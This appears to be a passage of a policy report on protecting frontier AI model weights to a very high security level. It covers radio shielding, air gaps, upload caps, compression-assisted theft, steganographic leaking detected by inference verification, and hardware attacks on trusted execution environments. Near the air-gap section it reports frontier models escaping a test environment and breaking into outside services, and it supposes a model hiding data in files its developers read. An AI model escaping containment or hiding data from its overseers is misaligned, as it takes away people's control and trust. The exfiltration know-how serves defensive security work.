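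The draft leaves open how much attenuation the racks need, but published experiments give a rough idea. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power ten-billion-fold, shortens the range by a factor of 100,000. Xiao, Feng and Han received a GPU's radio signal at 14 metres; with that shielding, the same receiver would have to be almost touching the rack to detect it. With only 60 decibels, the range would be 1.4 centimetres. The argument for the full 100 decibels therefore depends on receivers far better than the ones researchers have used, or on shielding that performs worse in daily use than it did when new.

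A thin metal screen that stops radio waves lets slowly changing magnetic fields through, as the Faraday cage experiment showed. Blocking them takes thick steel or special magnetic alloys. A metre of guarded floor around the rack may achieve the same result more cheaply.

### Cooling and power at full scale

A shielded enclosure works only if the metal is continuous, but a rack of AI chips needs power, cooling and data connections, and each requires a hole. Data connections are the easiest to handle, because glass fibre doesn't conduct electricity and can pass through a narrow metal tube without carrying stray signals out. Each copper cable would need a filter.

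Cooling is harder. Shielded rooms usually let air in through a metal honeycomb, whose narrow cells block radio waves below a certain frequency. The densest AI racks produce too much heat for air alone, so they use liquid in pipes. A metal pipe joined to the shield all the way round can block radio waves the same way, but water shortens the waves, so a pipe that blocks a given frequency when empty may let it through when full. Water also absorbs microwaves, which reduces the leakage, so engineers would have to measure the result for each design. They would also have to keep rubber hoses and plastic fittings from leaving gaps in the shield.

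The number of racks makes all of this harder. Some AI racks draw 100 kilowatts or more. At 100 kilowatts each, a 300-megawatt site would have about 3,000 racks, each with its own door, power filters and coolant pipes. The filters have to carry the rack's full current without overheating. Door seals wear out with use, and a single bent contact can ruin the shielding on a rack that passed its test when new, so the site would need to retest thousands of enclosures regularly. Shielding a whole hall would mean fewer but much larger doors and pipes, and it wouldn't block signals from reaching a receiver hidden inside the hall.

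Thiergart and colleagues list a related open question about how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share. A common water loop or power supply could connect areas that are otherwise separate.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 sites can be built today with proven technologies. That conclusion applies to purpose-built sites that run finished models, with fixed software and limited connections. RAND recommends these sites for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, but calls for detailed design and prototypes first. A site that trains frontier models would be different, because researchers keep changing the software and the chips exchange huge amounts of data.

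### How realistic is the threat?

RAND asked its experts how feasible each route to the weights was, and side channels were among the routes they disagreed about most. The experts tended to agree about ordinary hacking, but much less about methods that academics seldom study or that only a few attackers use.

No published research has shown a way to read a large model's weights from across a room, and the known methods fall short by many orders of magnitude. A cryptographic key is much easier to steal. Genkin and colleagues did it with a phone more than a decade ago, and with malware on the machine it takes seconds. A laboratory that guards only against terabytes leaving the building would therefore overlook the theft of a key, which is more likely.

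Ordinary data centres have little protection against intruders or escaping signals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank survey of widely used standards, found that outside classified settings these standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations, the signals that equipment leaks. A company could therefore pass its usual audits without anyone having measured what its racks emit.

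How far intelligence services are ahead of universities remains in dispute, and the people who know can't say. A laboratory can move cables, fit filters and tighten its inspections in an existing building. Shielded racks are harder to add later because they are heavier and bulkier and need their own pipes and filters. A laboratory that leaves no room for them in its plans may have to rebuild the hall if intelligence services turn out to be far ahead.

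## Can the machines be cut off from the outside world and still be useful?

Shielding blocks signals that a computer gives off by accident. Far more data leaves on purpose, through a network cable or on a portable drive, and an air gap removes the cable. But a model that can't receive questions or send answers is useless, so RAND and Thiergart et al. both allow some data to cross the gap. The amount they allow affects how safe the weights are and how much work the laboratory can do.

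### Two designs for an isolated network

RAND's rules for a completely isolated network require review of everything that leaves, including printed pages. Several people must approve each extraction, and extractions should be rare. The data must be encrypted and carried on media that are easy to destroy and hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. RAND suggests optical discs. For a two-terabyte model, the limit would be 20 gigabytes, a little less than an ordinary Blu-ray disc holds. No more than 50 gigabytes a month can leave by all routes combined. The one exception is for weights sealed inside an HSM-like device.

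Most people have to work on site, because RAND allows outside connections to the isolated network only for production-critical uses. In the isolated rooms RAND describes for SL3, engineers can run any code they like on the weights, provided no electronic device enters or leaves. RAND assumes that people can't carry much information out on paper or in their heads.

By contrast, the draft standard lets researchers reach the model from offices in other cities, but it allows only tested and signed code to run in a Weight Enclave and bans interactive programming there. Hardware limits outgoing data to a fixed maximum rate. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes a similar measure and gives a low-bandwidth cable as an example of suitable hardware. Thiergart and colleagues let each laboratory choose the rate, based on the size of its model and how long a theft would have to take to become pointless.

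Someone who smuggles a memory card into RAND's room may be able to copy weights onto it straight away. In the draft's enclave, the same person would also have to get around the rule on signed code. But the draft's network extends into every remote office, which gives an attacker many more places to start.

The links between those offices and the data centre cross ground that the laboratory doesn't control, so the draft's air gap depends partly on encryption. Each link has two encryption devices from different suppliers, following what the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls the "Rule of Two". Both must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, which includes protection against physical tampering. US agencies and their contractors can get encryptors certified by the NSA to a higher standard, called Type 1. Thiergart and colleagues say these may be preferable if the government cooperates, and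 they have not settled whether Level 3 is enough against a top state.

Using two encryptors in a row also makes the link less reliable. An encryptor at this level should fail closed, meaning that it cuts the connection when it breaks and never passes readable data, so the remote office loses access to the model if either device breaks. The draft lists backup arrangements as an open question. Encryption also does not stop an attacker who controls a terminal at one end, where the data are readable.

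Under the draft, all incoming data, including images, sound, video and code, must first pass detectors in a staging area. Data that fails is quarantined, and people review all or a sample of it. The laboratory records which detector version cleared which data so that it can rescan that data when the detectors improve.

People can check only a tiny part of this material. RAND mentions a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes. If it were all plain text, reading it once at 250 words a minute would take about 60,000 years of full-time work. Reviewers therefore see mainly what the detectors have flagged, and the detectors miss the best-made poisoned documents.

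### How long would the weights take to get out?

A thief who could use the whole monthly allowance of 50 gigabytes on RAND's isolated network would need 40 months to steal a two-terabyte model. SL5 also includes the measures from RAND's SL4, one of which limits all network output each year to a fraction of the weights' size. RAND's example is 5 per cent, which for this model is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25,000 bits a second, less than half the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. At that rate, the theft would take 20 years.

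The monthly cap is looser because it also covers discs and documents. Over a year it allows 600 gigabytes, or 30 per cent of this model. The 5 per cent limit grows with the model but the monthly cap doesn't, so the cap would be stricter for a model larger than 12 terabytes.

But a thief doesn't need every bit. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight. This fourfold compression cuts the 40 months to 10 and the 20 years to 5. Many large models also consist of "experts", parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND thinks that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It advises laboratories to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size.

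That advice may not be cautious enough. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies compress a model so that it still runs quickly, but a thief only has to be able to restore it later. The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, by a factor of about 16, then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of its original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6 per cent. Random weights that went through the same retraining scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file. The researchers estimate that a thief could compress a model by a factor of between 16 and 100.

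| What the thief has to move | At 50 GB a month | At 5% of 2 TB a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights (2 TB) | 40 months | 20 years |
| Compressed 4 times (500 GB) | 10 months | 5 years |
| Compressed 10 times (200 GB) | 4 months | 2 years |
| Compressed 16 times (125 GB) | 2½ months | 15 months |
| Compressed 100 times (20 GB) | 12 days | 10 weeks |

The last row has the weakest support, because the most extreme ratios come mainly from measurements of how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and a close match does not guarantee that the restored model works well. Brown and colleagues also tested a model with 7 billion weights, compressing it about tenfold and giving it much less retraining. It scored 48.5 per cent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25. But they found that larger models seemed easier to compress, which would make frontier laboratories' weights easier to steal.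 The ratios also assume that the weights start at 16 bits, so they should be divided by four for a model already stored at 4 bits.

Even the better-supported factor of 16 makes a big difference, because a slower theft gives the defenders more chances to notice. In Brown and colleagues' model, the defenders have the same chance of detecting the thief each day. If that chance were 1 per cent, a theft lasting two and a half months would finish undetected nearly half the time, while one lasting 40 months would have less than one chance in 100,000 of doing so.

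A laboratory can offset the effect of compression by basing its annual limit on the compressed size of the weights. Five per cent of 125 gigabytes is about 6 gigabytes a year, or 1,600 bits a second, and at that rate stealing the compressed weights would again take 20 years. RAND's cap of 50 gigabytes a month isn't adjusted for compression, and for a two-terabyte model it looks too generous against an OC5 operation that can last for years. The approval rule helps, since the thief would have to hide the weights in material that several reviewers approve. But 50 gigabytes of text is about eight billion words, which nobody can read in a month, so approval is useful only if the laboratory stays far below the cap.

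These limits still cannot protect an encryption key, because it is so short. At 25,000 bits a second, a 256-bit key would leak in about a hundredth of a second.

### Is useful output small enough?

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that because the weights are so large, a cap on uploads might stop a thief even after a total compromise of the servers, while customers still got their answers. Thiergart and colleagues note that this assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. If it isn't, the laboratory needs some other control. RAND adds that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. A 20-gigabyte model would fit within a single month's allowance.

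RAND's experts argued about rate limits more heatedly than about most measures. Some thought the limits were an extremely useful way to prevent theft and would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and could not be imposed without severely harming legitimate users. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind, since the numbers for a research group are very different from those for a public service.

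If 1,000 researchers shared RAND's 50 gigabytes a month, each could take out 50 megabytes, or about eight million words, which is plenty for people reading text. But Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind automated research, in which copies of the model write continuously. A copy producing 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, writes half a gigabyte a month. About a hundred copies would use up the allowance if all their text left the isolated network, so the laboratory would have to keep most of the work inside and send out only conclusions.

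Public access is much harder to fit under a cap. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte in size. A cap high enough to serve customers would then let a thief take the model in about a day. A terabyte a day is also 600 times RAND's monthly allowance. Readers of the post disputed the figures, but one reader's alternative of 1 to 10 terabytes for both the model and each data centre's daily text leads to much the same conclusion. A one-day theft would use the whole cap, and another reader asked whether anyone would fail to notice every request to OpenAI failing for 24 hours. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity, so with monitoring the theft would take considerably longer than a day.

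The post proposes compressing the answers before they cross the boundary, which allows a tighter cap. A language model can predict most of an ordinary answer, so if a copy of that model runs outside the boundary, the server only has to send the parts the copy would get wrong. This reduced chat text to about 9 per cent of its size without changing a word. When the researchers also let the model shorten its answers to mathematics and coding problems, the text shrank to about 3 per cent. Even at 3 per cent, a terabyte a day would come to 900 gigabytes a month, 18 times RAND's cap.

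The most extreme method could fit under the limit on outgoing data. A weaker model outside the boundary tries the problem and asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions, so the answers take up only ten bits. On easier tests, this fixed between 23 and 72 per cent of the problems that the weak model had got wrong and the strong model could solve. On harder tests, it fixed between 7 and 38 per cent. Few customers would pay frontier prices for results so far below what the strong model can do.

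Checking the model's answers can also slow a thief. An attacker who controls a server can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies through small choices of wording, which is called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that uses the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. A separate, trusted computer repeats the calculation with the same seed and should get almost the same words. Tiny rounding differences between machines cause some mismatches even without an attack, and the attacker can hide data only within the narrow margin allowed for these. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the hidden flow to less than half a per cent of the traffic. The paper estimates that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

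The checks protect short secrets much less effectively. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a detector that can raise an alarm after any response. Some attackers who knew the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token stayed undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,500 tokens, which fits easily into 250 ordinary answers. The weights and their keys therefore need separate protection, and the keys should never be on a machine that answers customers.

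Laboratories have begun to use output limits, though at a lower level of security. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. These controls were part of a package aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would find it very hard to finish copying the weights before being detected. As a side benefit, it reported, engineers had to find out what was leaving their systems and why.

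### What a laboratory gives up

The most obvious loss from isolating a model to this standard is public access. Until someone builds the devices RAND describes, which resemble hardware security modules (HSMs), a company has to choose between isolating a model and selling it.

Training across several sites may also become impractical. Data centres that train a model together keep exchanging gradients, which are lists of how much to change each weight. For a two-terabyte model, a full gradient can be about as large as the model itself, so a single uncompressed exchange would use up 40 months of RAND's allowance. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that each site could instead do part of a reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and swap gradients once a day on encrypted drives. RAND's limit on media would rule this out, since each exchange would fill 100 discs of 20 gigabytes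 and exceed the same monthly allowance. A laboratory could avoid the problem by training at one very large site, if it can get enough electricity there.

Software updates are a smaller but constant burden. RAND's SL3 measures, which also apply at SL5, require critical fixes on production systems within seven days. On an isolated network, someone has to bring in every fix, and a malicious update could come in the same way. Delaying fixes is also dangerous, because an intruder who gets in can use flaws for which the vendor has already released fixes.

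Both designs would hinder research on the weights themselves, but in different ways. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, often test ideas by changing a few lines of code and checking the result, dozens of times a day. Under the draft's ban on interactive programming, they would need a test and a signature before each new attempt. RAND's rooms may allow quick experiments, but only for a few people on site. RAND's SL3 benchmark limits direct access on an isolated network to 50 people. RAND also notes that much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability gives its users full access to the weights, so laboratories would have to replace it or keep it inside an isolated room.

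### How attackers have crossed real air gaps

Intelligence services have been getting into isolated networks since at least the 2000s. In 2010 William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described how a program known as Agent.btz had breached American military networks in 2008. Someone had plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the program spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn said this gave a foreign intelligence agency a way to send data to its own servers, but he did not say how much, if any, was sent. The clean-up reportedly took 14 months, and the Pentagon banned USB drives for a time.

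Stuxnet reached the Natanz enrichment plant through suppliers and a USB device. It could spread from a drive without anyone opening a file, because of a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut files. Its makers had programmed the attack in advance, and because its purpose was sabotage, it did not need to bring data out. The best-known version began spreading in June 2009, and a security company found it a year later. The security company Symantec later traced an earlier version to 2007.

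The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 sets of malware then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. All attacked Windows machines and used USB drives to move data across the gap. Most first infected a computer with internet access and waited for someone to plug in a drive. The malware copied itself onto the drive, collected files on the isolated side, and sent them out when the drive was plugged back into the connected computer. The rest involved no internet-connected computer and seemed to rely on a person at the site to carry the drive. About half could only bring data out. The others could also receive commands, usually simple ones such as to steal files of a certain kind.

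*Yet Another Government-Sponsored Malware* (Schneier, 2016) discusses a state-sponsored program that used USB drives with a hidden storage area that Windows could not display. A guard who opened such a drive on an ordinary computer would see nothing unusual.

Several of the 17 malware frameworks were active for many years before anyone exposed them. ESET attributes this partly to isolation, because security companies find new malware through reports that their software sends over the internet, and an air-gapped machine sends none. The public record is therefore probably incomplete, and the missing cases may well be the most skilful. ESET found no confirmed use of covert signalling by sound, radio or similar emissions, but such attacks would also be the hardest to find.

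More recent attacks have followed the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019, and a government organisation in a European Union country several times between May 2022 and March 2024. At the embassy, according to SecurityWeek, one tool carried programs onto isolated machines by USB drive, and another collected files and sent them out. Tech Monitor reports that the group took emails, documents, images, archives and encryption keys. ESET published its findings in October 2024, more than five years after the first known activity at the embassy.

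The accounts of GoldenJackal describe the kinds of files taken but give no total. Emails, documents and keys are small, and a few megabytes can be very valuable to a spy. The keys would have fitted on any USB drive in one trip, but a frontier model is much larger. If an unsuspecting employee carried a drive with 10 gigabytes free back and forth, moving two terabytes of weights would take 200 trips, or 13 if the thief compressed the weights by a factor of 16.

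### What the breaches say about isolation

In each of these cases, the attacker got in because someone carried a storage device across the air gap, usually without knowing what was on it. Stuxnet also exploited suppliers, who have a legitimate reason to bring equipment in, and the offline programs in ESET's study seem to have needed a willing helper. The cases are therefore stronger evidence against allowing USB drives and unchecked visitors than against disconnecting the machines.

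RAND's choice of optical discs is an improvement over USB drives, which contain a small processor and can identify themselves to a computer as a keyboard. A write-once disc holds only data, and nobody can change that data after writing it, so malware on the isolated machines could not use the same disc to send files out and receive new instructions. A disc can still carry a malicious file, so somebody has to check it on the way in.

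The draft's rule for large transfers is more worrying. Moving weights or gradients between enclaves would mean sending encrypted drives back and forth, perhaps every day, and attackers have used drives more than any other route. Encryption protects the contents if a drive is stolen in transit, but it does not stop an infected machine at one end from putting something extra on the drive for the machine at the other.

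Some of the weaknesses come from isolation itself. A useful network has to take in data and fixes and send out results, so some route across will always exist. An isolated network is also harder to monitor from outside. For this second problem, RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for sending monitoring logs through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, to a separate network that is otherwise air-gapped. An intruder then cannot edit the logs already sent. RAND also calls for test software inside the protected area that constantly tries to contact the internet, so that the security team learns about a forgotten connection before an attacker does.

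The most prominent escape of 2026 involved forgotten or badly closed connections. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its frontier models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It later raised the number of compromised services to four. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the environment relied on network restrictions meant to block internet access, and that the models got around them. The machines did not have a true air gap, so the escape is evidence about software barriers rather than physical disconnection.

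Several security specialists told Alspach that tests of such models now need a real air gap, on dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or other systems. An air gap would have removed the kind of path the OpenAI models used. But people would still carry discs, drives and updates in and out, and a capable model could try to hide something in a file that its developers expect to read.

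## What hardware could hold the weights without ever releasing them?

An air gap keeps the weights off the internet, but they are still files that an intruder or a dishonest employee with the right access could copy. RAND's alternative is a device that runs the model but has no function for reading the weights out.

### From signing keys to model weights

The idea comes from the hardware security modules (HSMs) that guard some of the internet's most sensitive keys. When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate that confirms the site's identity. A chain of digital signatures links that certificate to the root key of a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to verify websites' identities. Anyone who copied a root key could impersonate almost any site, but the authority still has to use the key. It therefore stores the key in an HSM, which takes in a document,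 signs it inside the casing and returns only the signature.

RAND wants to treat weights the same way. The whole model, not just its decryption key, would exist only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. The TEE would allow only inference (running the model to get an answer) and fine-tuning (training it a little further on new examples).

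Even fine-tuning has to be restricted, because a user who could choose any loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors, could pick one whose score reveals the weights. RAND wants the device's circuits to enforce the restrictions so that a software flaw can't remove them. If the laboratory trains the model on the isolated network, as RAND expects, it must load the weights into the device there, and that device is the only storage that may leave the network.

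RAND considers this kind of hardware far more robust than its other proposals. No person or group could access the weights except through a few fixed functions, and staff would have fewer settings to get wrong.

Keys are easier to protect this way than weights, though. Decades of cryptographic research support the claim that a signature gives away practically nothing about the key that made it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda co-written by Nevo and Dan Lahav, who also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, no equivalent body of work exists for an AI model's answers. The hardware would also be much more complicated, because a device for weights would need something close to a full GPU, while existing HSMs contain fairly simple cryptographic circuits.

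RAND requires the casing to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a standard with only four levels, and does not explain the discrepancy. The footnote cites only the standard, which NIST published in March 2019. RAND may have meant Level 4, the highest, but nothing in the report confirms this. Gekker and colleagues point out that the standard's designers did not explicitly have state attackers in mind, so correcting the number would not settle how strong the casing must be. Gekker and colleagues call for a new specification that covers active detection of intrusions, automatic erasure of secrets, and defences against electromagnetic and power analysis.

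### What RAND left unanswered

One of several unsolved design questions RAND listed is how much freedom the laboratory should have to choose the model's internal structure and loss function. A device built for a single model design would be easier to secure, but it might not be able to run the next model.

A large model also has to be spread across several chips. At about 200 gigabytes of memory per chip, the weights of a two-terabyte model fill ten chips and leave no memory for computation. The casing must therefore either enclose all the chips, with their power and cooling, or allow sealed units to exchange data. During training, the chips also have to keep their weights synchronised, and RAND doesn't say whether or how the device should support this.

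A popular service needs many copies of its model, so RAND also asks whether one device should be able to copy its weights to another. Without this ability, staff have to load every new device on the isolated network and carry it out, which is slow when demand rises suddenly. Allowing devices to copy weights gives each one an output for them, so the weights' safety depends on how reliably the device can authenticate the recipient.

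The last problem is that someone might work out the weights from what the device returns. Gradients are especially revealing. In a simple layer that multiplies its inputs by its weights, the gradients with respect to the inputs are combinations of those weights, so someone with enough of these gradients could solve for the weights. A device could keep all gradients inside, but spreading training over several sealed units requires sending gradients between them.

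Ordinary answers reveal much less, though the amount depends on how detailed they are. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. If the device also returned the model's probability for every possible token, as 16-bit numbers, each step would release 1.6 million bits, nearly 100,000 times as much. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely tokens, adding carefully measured noise, and watching for patterns of questions that look like an extraction attempt.

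RAND's limit on outgoing data still applies, because these devices would sit inside an environment that meets the SL4 rules. But RAND allows several such environments, each with its own copy of the weights, and a single device can count as one. For a two-terabyte model, a limit of five per cent per year allows each device roughly 800 tokens a second at four bytes a token, enough for about 16 users reading 50 tokens a second. A large fleet could therefore serve the public within the rule. However, an attacker who controlled 20 devices could steal a different twentieth of the weights from each and have the whole model in a year, so the separate limits are useful only if the devices don't share a weakness.

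### How confidential computing protects a model in use

Chip makers already sell part of what RAND describes, under the name confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the data to use it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during use as well.

The process starts with a root of trust, a small part of the chip on which the chip's other protections depend. The manufacturer builds into it a secret key that identifies the chip. When the chip starts up, the root of trust checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and records a cryptographic fingerprint of what it loaded.

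The chip then has to prove this to whoever holds the model's decryption key, a step called attestation. It signs the fingerprint with a key that only genuine hardware should have. The holder checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software, and releases the decryption key only if both checks pass.

The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them in memory that the rest of the computer, known as the host, can't read. This should hold even if an attacker controls the host's operating system. When several chips share the work, they first attest to each other and then encrypt everything they exchange. Thiergart and colleagues also specify that the chip must block the host's access to the memory before decrypting anything, and must finish encrypting the results before restoring access.

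In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, and RAND included it in SL4. RAND added that the decryption key must never leave the TEE, and that the TEE should run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's response. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to their production systems, but they describe the gap between demonstrations and production as substantial. Most of the work concerns inference, although training uses the same weights.

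### Where Nvidia's chips fall short

Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends a TEE on the server's central processor (CPU) to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and an Intel CPU. The GPU starts in a confidential state, and the hardware encrypts both its connection to the CPU and the NVLink connections between GPUs. Someone who wants to send the system secret data checks an attestation from the CPU and one from the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain passes verification.

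Thiergart and colleagues compared commercial chips with what SL5 would need and used Blackwell as their example.

| What the draft standard requires | What Blackwell offers |
|---|---|
| A built-in identity and attestation | A signed report from the GPU on its own state |
| Encrypted links between chips | Encrypted NVLink |
| Memory closed to the host, under the GPU's own control | Isolation that depends on the CPU's TEE |
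| A check that only authorised code runs | A check that depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Tamper protection wherever data are unencrypted | None promised, since the threat model excludes physical attacks |
| A defence against harmful combinations of permitted operations | None |

A GPU with no flaws of its own can still be exposed because it relies on the CPU. *PAL*M* (2026), which presents a research system that uses attestation to prove facts about AI models, describes this reliance in Nvidia's earlier H100. The GPU's memory is protected only once the host software assigns the GPU to a protected virtual machine on the CPU. That virtual machine must then request and check the GPU's attestation. If an attacker has broken the CPU's TEE, this check is no longer reliable.

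The other gap is the exclusion of physical attacks. *PAL*M* also excludes them, so it doesn't cover swapped GPUs or devices that tap a server's memory. The draft standard, by contrast, calls for tamper protection around the computing cores as well as the root of trust, because the cores have to handle the weights in readable form.

A laboratory can't add these features to a finished chip, so Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to write them into purchase contracts and raise them with manufacturers while a chip is being designed. On delivery, the laboratory would test a sample to confirm that the host can't read the protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Tampering in transit is a separate problem.

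Even a chip that met every requirement would depend on the manufacturer keeping its signing key secret, because anyone who stole the key could sign firmware that switches off the other protections. RAND notes that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys.

### What cheap equipment has exposed

Physical attacks on TEEs turned out to be much cheaper than many people had assumed. In late 2024, researchers disclosed BadRAM, an attack that used $10 of equipment to break the TEE protections of AMD, which together with Intel makes most server CPUs. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers followed it in 2025 with Battering RAM, an attack by a team from KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities.

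The Battering RAM attack uses a small module that sits between a server's processor and its memory. KU Leuven puts its cost at less than 50 euros. The module works normally at first, then lets an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack affects Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used TEEs, on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type.

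WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, eavesdrops on memory without changing it. Its equipment costs less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers obtained an SGX machine's attestation key in no more than 45 minutes. With that key, an attacker can pass off an unprotected computer as genuine SGX hardware and read everything users send to it.

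TEE.fail is the attack that matters most for AI, because it works on newer servers with DDR5 memory and also affects Nvidia's system. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) again spent less than $1,000, on a type of set-up that earlier work had priced at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They also took signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a feature AMD had added to stop similar software attacks.

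With the Intel keys, the researchers could forge the CPU's half of the attestation. They then presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so they didn't have to break the GPU. Their AI software appeared to be fully protected while running without any TEE protection. Thiergart and colleagues identified this weakness. A user who sent weights to that machine would have given the researchers access to them.

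Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all exploit the way these servers encrypt memory. Encrypting the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who can't read the data can still see when it repeats, and may be able to work out a key from the pattern. The version of SGX in ordinary PCs avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte, about what a large model needs.

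Intel and AMD treat these attacks as out of scope because their TEEs are not meant to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reports that both companies published advisories about TEE.fail, but according to SC Media, neither plans to release a fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so the researchers expect the attack to work for the foreseeable future.

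*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that AMD has introduced defences against some attacks on memory, but it also describes a newer attack that needs only software. Researchers ran their own code on the security processor of AMD's EPYC Milan server chips and extracted the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. Guards and locked doors do not stop this attack, though the attacker first needs a high level of control over the machine.

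### What the attacks mean for a guarded site

Chip makers expect the data-centre operator to supply the physical security, which is more reasonable for an SL5 site than for a public cloud because a Red Zone has mantraps, escorts and a rule that nobody works alone. An attacker would need a willing insider or a module that arrived with the equipment. An OC5 operation may have either, and an intelligence service could make a much smaller and better hidden version of the device that costs hobbyists $1,000. Regular inspections would therefore have to include the memory slots.

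An attacker can also avoid the site by buying a server of the same type, extracting its attestation key without time pressure, and using the key to pose as a genuine machine when a laboratory sends out weights. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places, rather than any processor that can prove it is genuine. This is fairly easy for a laboratory that runs its models only in its own data halls, where it can keep a list of every chip.

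Protecting the weights is much harder when they go to customers. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for models that run on other companies' machines. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine passes attestation checks. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses made-up evidence, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The standard also cannot distinguish an authorised key from one that an attacker has extracted from a chip, and the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks extract such keys.

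None of these attacks read weights out of a GPU's memory. High-end AI chips carry that memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for a listening device, and tapping the memory would take much more skill and better tools. This gives some protection against hobbyists, but it is weaker evidence that the weights are safe from a state, which can afford the specialised equipment that chip makers use to examine their own products.

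### When permitted operations add up to a leak

A chip that runs only signed code can still leak the weights if an attacker controls the order in which that code runs. AI chips run long series of small programs called kernels, each of which does a simple task, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or moving a block of data. The host computer usually decides which kernel runs next and on what data.

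Suppose one approved kernel moves data between two areas of protected memory and another encrypts an answer and sends it out. Both are necessary, and neither leaks anything when used as intended. But a compromised host could have the first kernel put part of the weights where the answer should be, and the second would then send it out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They found that current chips have no mechanism against it, and checking signatures doesn't help, because every signature is valid.

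One answer is to check the sequence of tasks as well as the programs. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend, has the chip's firmware confirm that tasks arrive in an approved order, so the host cannot assemble its own sequence. The design also lets the chip control access to its own memory and leaves the CPU out of the trusted code base, so an attack on the CPU like TEE.fail should not expose the model. A laboratory that wanted this would need its chip supplier to build it.

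The other answer is to give the host fewer pieces to combine. A fused kernel merges many small operations into one program that runs from start to finish without returning control to the host. The laboratory then has to verify that each fused kernel doesn't leak data, alone or combined with the others. It can do this without the chip maker's help, but the larger programs are harder to write and verify.

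Both methods suit inference best. A finished model repeats nearly the same steps for every token, so the laboratory could approve the sequence once. Interpretability research is the hardest case, because the code may change dozens of times a day. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either method is feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability, and whether chips with all the required features will be available in time.

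### The secure weight module in 2026

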